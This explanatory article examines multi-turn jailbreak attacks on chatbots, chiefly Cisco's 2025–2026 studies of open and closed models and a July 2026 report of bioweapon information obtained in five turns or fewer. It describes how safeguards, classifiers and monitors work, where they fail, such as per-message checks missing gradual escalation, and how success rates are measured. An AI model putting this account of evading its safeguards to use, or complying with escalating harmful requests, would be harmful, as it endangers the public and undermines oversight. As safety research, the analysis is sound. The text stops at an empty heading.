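# Multi-turn conversational attacks in Cisco's July 2026 chatbot biosecurity study

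## How chatbots are kept from giving out weapons information

In late July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that researchers at Cisco, an American maker of network equipment and security software, had got the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google respectively, to give out information about biological weapons. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* reports that the researchers gradually led each chatbot around its restrictions in five turns of conversation or fewer. Amy Chang, who heads Cisco's research on AI threats, said that no developer can completely protect a model from a user who is persistent enough.

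A turn is one user message and the chatbot's reply to it. The chatbot runs on a language model, a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model keeps no memory of a chat between replies, so each time the user sends a message, the service gives it the conversation so far and any standing instructions from the developer. The model writes its next reply from all of this text, which engineers call the context. A reply in the fifth turn therefore depends on the four turns before it, including the chatbot's own replies.

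One of OpenAI's tests shows that a model can continue a conversation it took no part in, using only the text in its context instead of memory. Before releasing a new model in July 2026, the company removed the last reply from each of a set of old ChatGPT conversations and had the new model write another.

### The layers of protection

That test comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on three models named Sol, Terra and Luna. The report also describes the safeguards against dangerous answers.

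Refusal training, the innermost barrier, teaches the model to decline harmful requests. After a language model has learned from a very large body of text, the developer trains it further on sample requests and the kind of answer each should get. For biology, OpenAI used real user traffic, artificial examples and mixtures of the two, starting from threat scenarios that covered a broad range of dangerous agents. The model can refuse a request entirely or answer part of it. Since GPT-5, in 2025, OpenAI has used a method it calls safe-completions, which trains the model to help as far as it safely can and leave out the dangerous part.

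Models trained this way behave as intended most of the time. OpenAI tested this on requests from user traffic, artificial data and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Without help from other safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided an unsafe answer to 94.3% of the most serious biological requests, compared with 95.8% for GPT-5.5. It did not refuse 98.9% of harmless biology requests, up from 91.7% for GPT-5.5. The two changes may well be connected, since a model that refuses less readily is more useful to scientists but is also likely to answer a few more dangerous requests.

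Classifiers are models, separate from the chatbot, that read messages or replies and flag or block dangerous ones. A classifier on the user's message can stop the request or send it for closer inspection. In the GPT-5.6 system, a fast classifier first checks whether the text concerns biology and chemistry, or cybersecurity. Only flagged text goes on to a slower model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, so OpenAI doesn't have to run the slower check on unrelated conversations. The safety reasoner compares the chatbot's reply with a list of threats and blocks any reply that falls into a high-risk class.

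A classifier on the reply checks what the chatbot has written, so it can catch a dangerous answer to a question that looked innocent. It has to work quickly, because chatbots show their text while they are still writing it. Anthropic (2026), on its web page recording changes to its safety policy, describes a classifier that updates its score with each token. Sol and Terra also have activation classifiers, which monitor the numerical activity inside the model as it writes, rather than the text. If that activity suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check examines it, then resumes or ends the reply.

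OpenAI tested this monitoring system on a difficult set of biological examples. The check on user messages caught 87.7% of them, the check on replies caught 89.7%, and the system as a whole caught 94.8%. If the system counts an example as caught when either check flags it, and the two checks failed independently, it would miss only a little over 1% of the examples. It missed about 5%, which suggests that the two checks often miss the same examples. OpenAI also trains refusals and classifiers separately so that they are less likely to fail on the same requests.

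Outside testers have since found a case in which one safeguard made up for a weakness in another. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested several configurations of a later OpenAI model before its November release (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). An early version with the classifiers switched off rarely refused the requests in one of SecureBio's biological misuse tests, while every version with the full production safeguards refused them. After SecureBio reported the gap, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in that test.

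Account monitoring is slower than the safeguards above and draws on a user's past activity, including flags raised by classifiers. When an account passes a certain level of biological risk, OpenAI may run a deeper automated review, and staff sometimes examine the account too. Reviewers look for escalation or repeated attempts to get practical help that the rules forbid. The company can then watch the account more closely, apply stricter blocking, cut off advanced biology, or suspend or ban the user. In extreme cases it may contact the police, according to NTI's *Risky Business*, which describes the safeguards around an earlier product, ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) warn users that they can lose access for getting around the safeguards.

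Many people use OpenAI's models through another company's app, where one account may represent thousands of users. These companies can attach an identifier to each user's traffic, which lets OpenAI act against one user without affecting the others.

### One message, one conversation, one account

Suppose a shop limits each customer to two jars of discounted coffee. An assistant who judges each purchase alone will sell the same customer two jars five times in a row. An assistant who counts all five purchases together will see that the customer has bought ten jars. A manager with the loyalty-card records would also spot a customer who bought two jars every day for a week.

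A per-message safeguard assesses each message or reply on its own. A conversation-level safeguard assesses a reply together with everything said before it. An account-level safeguard assesses one user's activity across many conversations.

Some safeguards are hard to categorize as per-message or conversation-level. A classifier that checks replies is per-message if engineers give it only the latest reply, and conversation-level if they give it the whole exchange. The chat model always has the earlier turns in its context, but whether its refusals take them into account depends on its training examples. OpenAI writes that GPT-5.6's two-stage system scans messages in every conversation and that other automated systems search for unsafe patterns across conversations. In describing the monitor, OpenAI does not specify how much of the earlier exchange the safety reasoner reads when it judges a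 reply. In September 2026, in a text mainly about cybersecurity, OpenAI said that for its next model, Astra, it had worked on its safeguards' ability to handle context from several conversations.

### Why biology gets more protection than most subjects

Chatbots decline many kinds of request, from hate speech to help with fraud, but developers build special monitoring for only a few subjects. OpenAI explains its choice in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on capabilities that could lead to severe harm. By severe harm the company means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. To earn the closest tracking, a risk must also

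- have a plausible route from the model to the harm,
- be something OpenAI can measure,
- be new, in the sense that people could not have caused the same harm as easily with the tools of 2021,
- do its damage at once or in a way that nobody can repair.

OpenAI treats biology and chemistry as a single category, alongside cybersecurity and the use of AI to speed up AI research. It puts biology first within that category because the worst biological threats are more severe than the worst chemical ones. Unlike poisons, some infectious agents spread from person to person.

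Medicine and vaccine research depend on much of the knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons, so a model trained to refuse the whole subject would also block legitimate work. GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, wrongly refused about three in ten harmless requests in the company's biology test. The Next Web reported that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during an outbreak of hantavirus, a dangerous infection that people usually catch from rodents.

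Developers try to ease the conflict by basing limits on who the user is. GPT-5.6 does not help the general public with some laboratory work that has both legitimate and harmful uses. Institutions that pass OpenAI's vetting can apply to its Trusted Access for Biology Research programme, which relaxes some of those limits. They are still monitored, and the most dangerous categories of help stay closed to everyone. This kind of access is part of OpenAI's biodefence plans.

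### OpenAI's High rating and Anthropic's ASL-3

In biology and chemistry, OpenAI rates a model High if it can give a novice (anyone with a basic technical background in the field) meaningful help towards creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. OpenAI measures this ability on versions of the model that almost never refuse, so a High rating does not imply that the released chatbot gives such help.

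A High rating requires OpenAI to protect the model from theft, with strict limits on which employees can access it. Before release, the model must also have safeguards against misuse that, in the framework's words, "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI can argue that users can't get the dangerous help out of the model, that monitoring will stop them before they do unacceptable damage, or that only trustworthy people have access. It can combine these arguments, as long as they cover every plausible route to the harm. OpenAI chooses a measure and a passing mark for each safeguard case by case, and the framework contains no general limit on how often a safeguard may fail. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence, and the company's leadership decides. A board committee can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it.

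The Critical level, above High, applies to a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or could carry out the whole process without human intervention. OpenAI commits to halting development of such a model until it has worked out adequate protections.

OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry in 2025, and did the same for all three GPT-5.6 models. Its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, have the same rating, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The framework may soon change, as OpenAI promised in August to extend it to training as well as release (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026).

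Anthropic's counterpart is AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections for models whose abilities pass certain thresholds. It has a deployment standard, against misuse, and a security standard, against theft of the model. An older version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which spelled out the levels, allowed the company to release a model past the threshold only with the ASL-3 safeguards in place, and required a further assessment to confirm that the model needed nothing stronger.

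The clearest description of those safeguards is in plans that Anthropic published in October 2024 and described as non-binding. The safeguards were mainly meant to keep models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic planned to check who gets special access, run classifiers on messages and replies in real time, review replies afterwards with slower, more thorough models, and quickly find and fix new ways around the safeguards. As a security measure, several people would have to approve any access to the model's weights, the files that hold what it has learned.

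ASL-3 is less central to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) than it used to be. The company rewrote the whole document in February 2026, and it now focuses on a public roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, with the safety levels in an appendix. Version 3.3, released in May, revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) calls the policy voluntary.

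### Attack success rate

Testers usually measure the strength of safeguards by the attack success rate, the share of test attempts that graders judge to have obtained the forbidden content. The rate depends on whether an attempt means a whole conversation or a single reply. If 12 of 100 five-turn conversations each contain one forbidden reply, the rate is 12% when counted by conversation and 2.4% when counted by reply, since there are 500 replies in total.

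The rate also depends on which requests are tested. Requests for insults and amateur legal advice will usually give a higher rate than requests about weapons, which most models refuse more consistently. Cisco's May 2026 study of 15 models used requests from the company's own collection, which included profanity and hate speech as well as more dangerous material.

Scores also depend on how replies are graded. Out of the same 100 replies, one grader might count as failures all 12 that touch on the forbidden subject, while another might count only the 3 that are of practical use. OpenAI cautions against comparing its own scores from different reports, because its policies, graders and test data change over time.

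An attack's success rate applies only to the safeguards running when it was measured. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on high-end chips to search automatically for attacks that work on many different requests, then tried the best one on a set of cybersecurity tasks. It succeeded on 83.0% of the tasks with blocking switched off, 10.0% with the safeguards in place at the time, and none after repairs. The last result covers only that one attack. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found other attacks of the same general kind on the cybersecurity safeguards in every round of its own testing, often within hours, and expects to find more.

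## Safety tests built on single messages, and the first doubts, up to 2025

Until about 2025, developers and outside testers judged chatbots largely by single-turn tests, in which a model gets one harmful request and gives one reply. A model that refused nearly all of a large, varied set of such requests was considered reasonably safe. Developers also presented better scores as better safety. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), for example, called the o1 models the company's most robust yet and cited large gains on its hardest jailbreak tests, which use requests worded to get around a model's refusals.

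The researchers who built the tests usually claimed less for them. Two of the most widely used were HarmBench and AILuminate.

### HarmBench

By early 2024, many research groups had published automated attacks on language models, and most groups tested theirs in their own way. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) counted at least nine different test set-ups in earlier papers, which made the results almost impossible to compare.

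HarmBench proposed a fixed list of 510 harmful behaviours that a model should refuse to carry out, 400 in text alone and 110 with an image. The researchers had GPT-4 condense the usage policies of four AI companies into one summary, then wrote by hand behaviours that break laws or widely held norms. The list covers seven subjects, from harassment to cybercrime. One subject combines chemical and biological weapons with drugs, so readers can learn little about biology in particular from an overall HarmBench score.

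Mazeika and colleagues also wanted requests that a search engine could not answer equally well. They therefore gave 100 of the text behaviours a background passage that the request refers to, which makes a ready-made answer hard to find online.

In the test, an attack method turns each behaviour into a number of inputs. The model replies once to each input, and a classifier marks the reply 1 if it carries out the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. For a behaviour y and inputs x₁ to x_N, the attack success rate (ASR) is the average mark:

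ASR = (1/N) × [c(f(x₁), y) + … + c(f(x_N), y)]

Here f(x) is the model's reply to input x, and c is the classifier's mark. Each mark depends on one input and one reply, so the formula does not account for follow-up questions.

Mazeika and colleagues made the test easy to repeat by having the model always choose its most probable next token, so the same input always gets the same reply. They also fixed replies at 512 tokens, because they found that reply length alone could shift the success rate by up to 30% under older grading methods. They then tested several classifiers on difficult cases, such as a reply that opens with a refusal and then complies. Many earlier classifiers handled these cases badly.

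Conversations are harder to standardise than single messages. The tester's second message depends on the model's first reply, so two models that answer differently soon face different tests. A thousand five-turn conversations also require five thousand replies, rather than the thousand needed for single requests, plus a person or another model to write the follow-ups. The grader may also have to decide whether replies that look harmless individually add up to a harmful answer.

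Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. No attack or defence was effective in every case, and large models resisted the attacks no better than small ones.

### AILuminate

MLCommons, a non-profit association that grew out of a project to measure the speed of AI systems, wanted a safety test that researchers, companies and regulators could all use. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0 of the test, which covers 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm, hate, privacy and indiscriminate weapons. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), Cisco's later report on closed models, reports that the test has over 43,000 prompts.

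AILuminate scores a chatbot's single reply to each prompt. A group of language models trained for the purpose marks the reply as acceptable or not, and people check a small share of the marks. The chatbot gets a grade on a five-step scale from Poor to Excellent, overall and for each hazard. Developers can practise on some prompts, but MLCommons keeps the others hidden, which makes it harder to train a model to pass the test.

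Ghosh and colleagues write that single exchanges allow a precise assessment of immediate dangers. They also list what version 1.0 leaves out:

- hazards that emerge over a long dialogue,
- the dynamics of multi-turn conversation, and risks that depend on context,
- the cumulative effects of repeated interactions.

A user who approaches a forbidden subject gradually could fall under any of these. Ghosh and colleagues left multi-turn tests for future versions and warned that no evaluation can guarantee safety.

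While building the 2024 trial version, people at MLCommons noticed flaws that could give users a false sense of safety, and they began to collect them along with possible fixes. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) presents BenchRisk, a method for judging how far people can rely on a benchmark, which started from that collection.

MLCommons has since added harder prompts. Its draft Jailbreak Benchmark v0.5 keeps AILuminate's hazards and grading, and measures how far a system's safety falls when testers try to get past its refusals. MLCommons says the draft's prompts are either text or text with an image. The finished version, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), followed in October 2026. In a May 2026 review of the field, Conley and Chang still classed both HarmBench and AILuminate as single-turn tests.

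Harder prompts lower the grades even without a longer conversation. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate under normal use, but every model tested did worse against jailbreak prompts.

### Safety scores that rise with general ability

A good safety score can also mislead if it mainly reflects a model's general ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely scores on common safety benchmarks follow general ability. The title is their term for presenting gains in ability as gains in safety.

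They started with 26 chat models and 12 ordinary tests of ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then calculated one capability score per model using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test scores that differs most between models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. They adjusted the safety scores so that higher always means safer.

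| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (researchers use it to study the supervision of advanced AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer, over several turns | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating different groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
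| HarmBench, with three kinds of jailbreak | Resisting the attacks | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking hazardous biological knowledge | −87.5% |

For comparison, the ordinary ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. ETHICS and TruthfulQA therefore correlate with general ability about as closely as many of those tests do. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined had this problem.

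Suppose a developer trains a larger model and its TruthfulQA score goes up. The developer can correctly report a higher score on a safety benchmark without having done any safety work, because a model that knows more will usually repeat fewer misconceptions. The same model probably also knows more hazardous biology, so a reader who takes the score as a sign of overall progress could conclude that the risk has fallen when it has risen.

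HarmBench doesn't have this flaw, since the more capable models in the study resisted its jailbreaks slightly less well, if anything. Conley and Chang cite meta-analyses as linking single-turn attack success rates to growth in capability, but Ren and colleagues' figures for HarmBench don't support that, and their analysis didn't include AILuminate. Adding turns doesn't fix the problem either, since MT-Bench uses multi-turn questions and its scores still follow capability closely.

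The results raise more concern about biosecurity than about HarmBench's validity as a test. Among these models, hazardous knowledge rose steeply with capability, while resistance to jailbreaks did not improve. If that pattern holds, a successful attack on a stronger model is likely to yield more dangerous information. But the models date from 2024 or earlier, and a correlation across models from different developers can't show what would happen if one developer put more effort into safeguards.

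### What OpenAI found in its own tests

By 2024, OpenAI's internal testing had shown that extended questioning could lead ChatGPT to give increasingly dangerous biological guidance, according to The Next Web, which drew on the Wall Street Journal's reporting of July 2026. This is one of the earliest reported signs that longer conversations were a problem in biology. The Next Web's article doesn't specify the model, the number of turns or the success rate, so readers can't tell from it how often this happened or whether the guidance would have worked. If the account is accurate, OpenAI knew of the weakness at least a year and a half before Cisco's biological tests reached the press.

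OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported a more reassuring result from the same period. OpenAI studied uplift, meaning how much a model improves a person's real ability to do something harmful, compared with other sources of help. GPT-4 gave the participating biology experts and students "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, which OpenAI considered too small to be conclusive.

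Both findings can be true, because the published study measured how much GPT-4 helped people with their tasks, while the reported internal finding concerned what a persistent user could get ChatGPT to disclose. A chatbot may disclose information that it should withhold and still add little to what the user could find elsewhere.

In 2025, OpenAI employees predicted that the company's models could become able to give meaningful help to someone with limited training in biology, according to The Next Web. That June, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that performance of 99%, or even one in 100,000, would not be enough. "We basically need, like, near perfection," he said (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

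Refusing 99% of dangerous requests is a low standard when a user is determined. If a model wrongly answers one dangerous request in 100, and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. HarmBench can't measure how repeating a request raises the chance of an answer, because its settings make the model give the same reply to the same input every time. In ordinary use, a chatbot's replies usually vary somewhat at random. In a conversation, the user can also read each reply and adjust the next message.

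### Cisco's test of eight open-weight models

*Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), which Cisco published in November 2025, compared the two kinds of test on eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

In the single-turn part, each model received 1,024 prompts from Cisco's private collection, with no follow-up. The multi-turn part used 96 harmful aims defined in advance. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, acted as both attacker and grader. As the attacker, it adapted its messages to the replies, in conversations that averaged five to ten turns. A conversation counted as a success if the attacker achieved its aim.

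| Model | Developer | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | Mistral | 21.97% | 92.78% | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct | Meta | 16.70% | 87.02% | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | 12.70% | 86.18% | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | DeepSeek | 18.07% | 79.65% | 4.4 |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 6.35% | 54.20% | 8.5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Zhipu AI | 7.42% | 48.36% | 6.5 |
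| GPT-OSS-20b | OpenAI | 6.35% | 39.66% | 6.2 |
| Gemma-3-1B-IT | Google | 15.33% | 25.86% | 1.7 |

Every model failed more often in conversation than on single messages, and the average attack success rate rose from 13.11% to 64.21%. Chang and colleagues describe the increase as two- to tenfold, but their rates for individual models work out to increases of 1.7- to 8.5-fold.

The single-turn scores also predicted the models' multi-turn rankings poorly. Phi-4 and GPT-OSS-20b tied for the best single-turn result, but Phi-4 failed considerably more often in the multi-turn test. Gemma ranked fifth on single prompts and first in the multi-turn test. OpenAI's jailbreak tests of GPT-OSS-20b had given refusal scores between 96.0% and 98.2%, which Chang and colleagues found roughly consistent with their single-turn result, but multi-turn attacks on the model succeeded about 40% of the time.

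Chang and colleagues attribute the differences to the developers' priorities. Mistral acknowledged that its model had no moderation mechanisms, Meta left developers to tailor safety to their own products, and Google stressed its safety work. The researchers inferred this explanation from the companies' technical reports and didn't test it. Gemma's small size could be another reason for its result. It has about one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, compared with 70 billion for the Llama model. A model that small may sometimes fail to write a harmful answer that the grader would count.

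It is uncertain how much of the gap comes from the conversation itself. Cisco chose the single-turn prompts and the multi-turn aims separately, so the two tests did not contain the same requests. The attacker also had several chances in each conversation. If every message independently had the average single-turn chance of success, five attempts would succeed at least once about half the time, and ten attempts about three-quarters of the time. The multi-turn average falls between those figures. Repeated attempts at the same request are unlikely to be fully independent, so repetition alone would probably succeed less often than this, but the study can't separate the effect of extra attempts from the effect of adapting to the replies.

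The number of conversations is unclear too. Chang and colleagues report 499 across all models, or about 62 per model, which would give a rate near 50% a margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points either way. But they tried five general approaches for each of the 96 aims, which makes 480 combinations, so 499 may be the number for each model. The margin would then be about 4 points. Neither margin is large enough to explain the jump for most of the models.

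Chang and colleagues warn that the grading may contain errors in both directions and that repeating the tests might not give identical results. They do not report comparing GPT-3.5 Turbo's judgements with those of human graders. Cisco also has a commercial interest in the subject. It ran the tests with a product it sells, and it states that the findings are partly meant to highlight the value of professional AI security products.

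The study gives no separate success rate for biological weapons. The harmful aims it tested included spreading misinformation and stealing data, and attacks had consistently high success rates in categories including manipulation, misinformation and malicious code.

It also left open how closed models would perform. People who download an open-weight model get its refusal training, but they have to supply any classifiers or account monitoring themselves. The developer of a closed model can run those safeguards on its own service and fix them when an attack succeeds. The models also differ in size and training, so a result for GPT-OSS-20b or Gemma-3-1B doesn't establish how ChatGPT or Gemini would perform. Chang and colleagues recommended further research on both kinds of model, and six months later Cisco published its results for 15 closed models.

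## Cisco's test of 15 closed models in May 2026

On 27 May 2026, Conley and Chang published *Proprietary Problems*, Cisco's study of closed models. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Attack success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single requests and from 7.89% to 88.30% for multi-turn conversations.

Most of the models complied with harmful requests more often in multi-turn conversations than in response to single prompts, but Amazon's three did so less often. The study covers many kinds of harmful requests and does not report a separate rate for biology. Its highest figure, 88.30%, comes from one setting of an xAI model, but a headline in The Next Web that July applied it to bioweapon queries.

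### The two tests

In the single-turn test, each model received 2,006 prompts, for a total of 30,090 across the 15 models. The multi-turn test consisted of 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, an average of about 466 attacks and 97 conversations per model.

Conley and Chang do not make clear how an attack relates to a conversation. They describe an attack as an interactive attempt in which the attacker can adapt over several turns, which suggests a complete exchange. But they also count about 4.8 attacks per conversation and record success on "attacker-response records", as if each attack were a single reply.

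In its November 2025 study of open-weight models, Cisco tried five general approaches on each of 96 aims, which may explain the numbers. If Cisco followed a similar plan in May, a "conversation" would be a group of about five attempts at one aim, and the multi-turn rate would be the share of attempts that succeeded.

If each reply counts as a separate attack, the share of conversations containing a forbidden answer could be much higher than the published rate. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had a multi-turn rate of 11.16%. At 4.8 replies per conversation, that could mean that about 11% of conversations had forbidden answers in every reply, or that about 54% had one each.

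Conley and Chang also don't say who or what wrote the attacker's messages. In the November study, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote them. Conley and Chang say they recorded turn depth but publish no success rates by turn, so readers can't tell whether attacks usually succeeded at the second message or the tenth.

### Rates for each model

The table lists the models by multi-turn rate, highest first. The single-turn rate for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from CSO Online's *AI models more vulnerable than claimed when faced with iterative attacks* (2026). For the other Claude models without an exact figure, the table shows the range that Conley and Chang give for the whole Claude family. GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano are not on Cisco's list of models whose two rates differ by more than 15 points, so the table shows the limits this implies.

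| Model | Developer | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | xAI | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | xAI | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Nova Micro | Amazon | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite | Amazon | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
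| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 3.64% | 16.20% | +12.56 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 2.19–3.64% | 13.53% | about +10 to +11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 2.19–3.64% | 13.36% | about +10 to +11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 2.19–3.64% | 12.97% | about +9 to +11 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | OpenAI | under 28% | 12.61% | 15 or less |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | OpenAI | under 28% | 12.18% | 15 or less |
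| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | Amazon | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

Two models failed against more than half of the multi-turn attacks. They raise the average attack success rate to about 27.5%, while the median was 16.20%, for Claude Opus 4.6. A typical closed model in this study therefore resisted most multi-turn attacks, but it failed often enough to worry anyone who relies on its refusals alone.

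The single-turn results poorly predicted some of the differences between models in multi-turn conversations. Attack success rates for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 were about half a percentage point apart on single requests, but in conversations, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded more than twice as often as those on Claude Opus 4.5.

xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast appears twice because users can run it with or without reasoning, a mode in which a model works through a problem before it answers. With reasoning on, the multi-turn rate fell by 44.83 points and the single-turn rate by about 10. Conley and Chang used the same testing system for both settings, so this is the closest thing in the study to a controlled comparison. They don't test why reasoning helped. It may give the model a chance to notice where a conversation is heading, but a result from one model can't confirm that or show that reasoning would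 protect others as much.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano also did better than the larger GPT-5.4, with multi-turn attack success rates about half as high. As with Gemma in the November study, the reason could be firmer refusals or weaker answers.

### Margins of error

Every rate in the table is an estimate from a limited number of attempts. Conley and Chang measure the uncertainty with a standard formula. If a share p of n independent attempts succeeds, the 95% margin of error is

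±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The margin narrows as the number of attempts grows, and for a fixed number of attempts it is widest when half succeed. For Nova Lite, p is 0.6361 and n is 2,006, so the formula gives 1.96 × √(0.6361 × 0.3639 / 2,006), or 2.11 points, which matches Cisco's published margin. No other model has a larger single-turn margin.

The margins below are this reference's own calculations, based on averages of 466 attacks and 97 conversations per model. The multi-turn margins are wider because each model faced fewer multi-turn attempts.

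If all 466 attacks on GPT-5.4 were independent, the 24.68% success rate would have a margin of error of about ±3.9 points. But attacks in the same conversation probably resemble one another. They may have the same aim, and a model that complies once may be more likely to comply again. In the extreme case, where all the attacks in a conversation succeed or fail together, the study has only 97 independent observations of GPT-5.4, and the margin grows to about ±8.6 points.

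| Model | Multi-turn success | Margin with 466 independent attacks | Margin with 97 independent conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 88.30% | ±2.9 | ±6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.35% | ±4.0 | ±8.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 43.47% | ±4.5 | ±9.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 24.68% | ±3.9 | ±8.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.16% | ±2.9 | ±6.3 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 7.89% | ±2.4 | ±5.4 |

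The true margins probably lie between the two columns. Even with the wider margins, GPT-5.4's multi-turn rate would be at least 16%, far above its single-turn rate of 2.74%. The increase for Claude Opus 4.5 and the effect of reasoning on Grok are also too large to be due to chance.

The order of the models is much less certain. GPT-5.4's multi-turn rate is 8.5 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6's. The margin of error on that difference is about 5 points if every attack is independent and about 11 if only the conversations are, so Claude looks clearly more resistant only under the first assumption. Nova 2 Lite has the lowest rate in the study, but it is 3.3 points below Claude Opus 4.5's, which is within the margin of error even if every attack is independent.

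Conley and Chang warn against reading much into small differences in rank. They note that their formula may understate the uncertainty, especially where there are few attempts, and that new runs or model updates could change the order. None of these margins accounts for grading mistakes or the choice of requests.

### Why the gap is not a clean effect of added turns

Conley and Chang call their single-turn and multi-turn tests paired because every model was given both. They do not say that the same requests appeared in both tests. Cisco's blog post about the study mentions "the same prompt banks", but this refers to testing all 15 models on the same material. There were 2,006 single-turn prompts and only about 466 multi-turn attacks per model, so most of the prompts can't have had a multi-turn attack of their own.

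Suppose a tester sends one request to Amazon's Nova Lite and stops after the reply. The tester then sends the same request in a new conversation, but can continue if the model refuses. The second attempt includes everything in the first, so it should succeed at least as often, apart from random variation.

Nova Lite's rate instead fell from 63.61% in the single-turn test to 28.87% in the multi-turn test, so something other than the added turns must have differed between them. The single-turn prompts may have requested content that Nova models readily produce, or used wording that works especially well on them. If Cisco counted each reply in a conversation as a separate attack, early refusals would also have lowered the multi-turn rate.

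The fall is easy to miss in reports of the study. SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026) opens with the claim that success rates rose sharply for every model, though it later describes the fall for Nova 2 Lite.

The same differences between the tests could have made the gaps for other models larger or smaller than the effect of conversation alone. Different requests are unlikely to explain all of Gemini 3 Pro's 55-point rise, but nobody can tell from these figures how much of it came from the conversation. Having several tries may also account for part of any rise.

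Conley and Chang cite a 2025 study by Singhania and colleagues, who found models 71% more vulnerable after five turns than in a single-turn test. A 71% increase would raise GPT-5.4's single-turn rate from 2.74% to only about 4.7%, but Cisco measured a multi-turn rate of 24.68%. The earlier study therefore supports Cisco's finding that multi-turn attacks succeed more often, but gives much less support for the size of the difference.

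A cleaner experiment would use the same requests and grading method for single-turn and multi-turn tests. Testers would send each request once, then repeat it in a conversation where they could respond to refusals. The difference between the two rates would then come from the chance to continue the conversation.

### Models without the finished product's filters

Cisco tested the models through their developers' APIs. Conley and Chang write that their results do not describe finished products, which may have content filters, system prompts and other controls. The rates therefore mainly reflect the models' refusal training.

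Some filters may have been active anyway. When Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley launched Cisco's public leaderboard of model security, which covers these models and others, they said they had added no safeguards of their own. But they noted that some cloud providers, which they didn't name, have built-in filters that customers can't switch off, so a score may partly reflect the provider's protection. If only some of the 15 models had such filters, the comparison between developers would be less fair than it looks.

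Chang told Help Net Security in *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* that added safeguards "attenuate risk but do not eliminate it" and that the base model sets the floor for any finished system. A product with good filters can still be much safer than the model inside it, especially in biology, but Cisco's study doesn't measure the difference.

### Requests chosen to be hard

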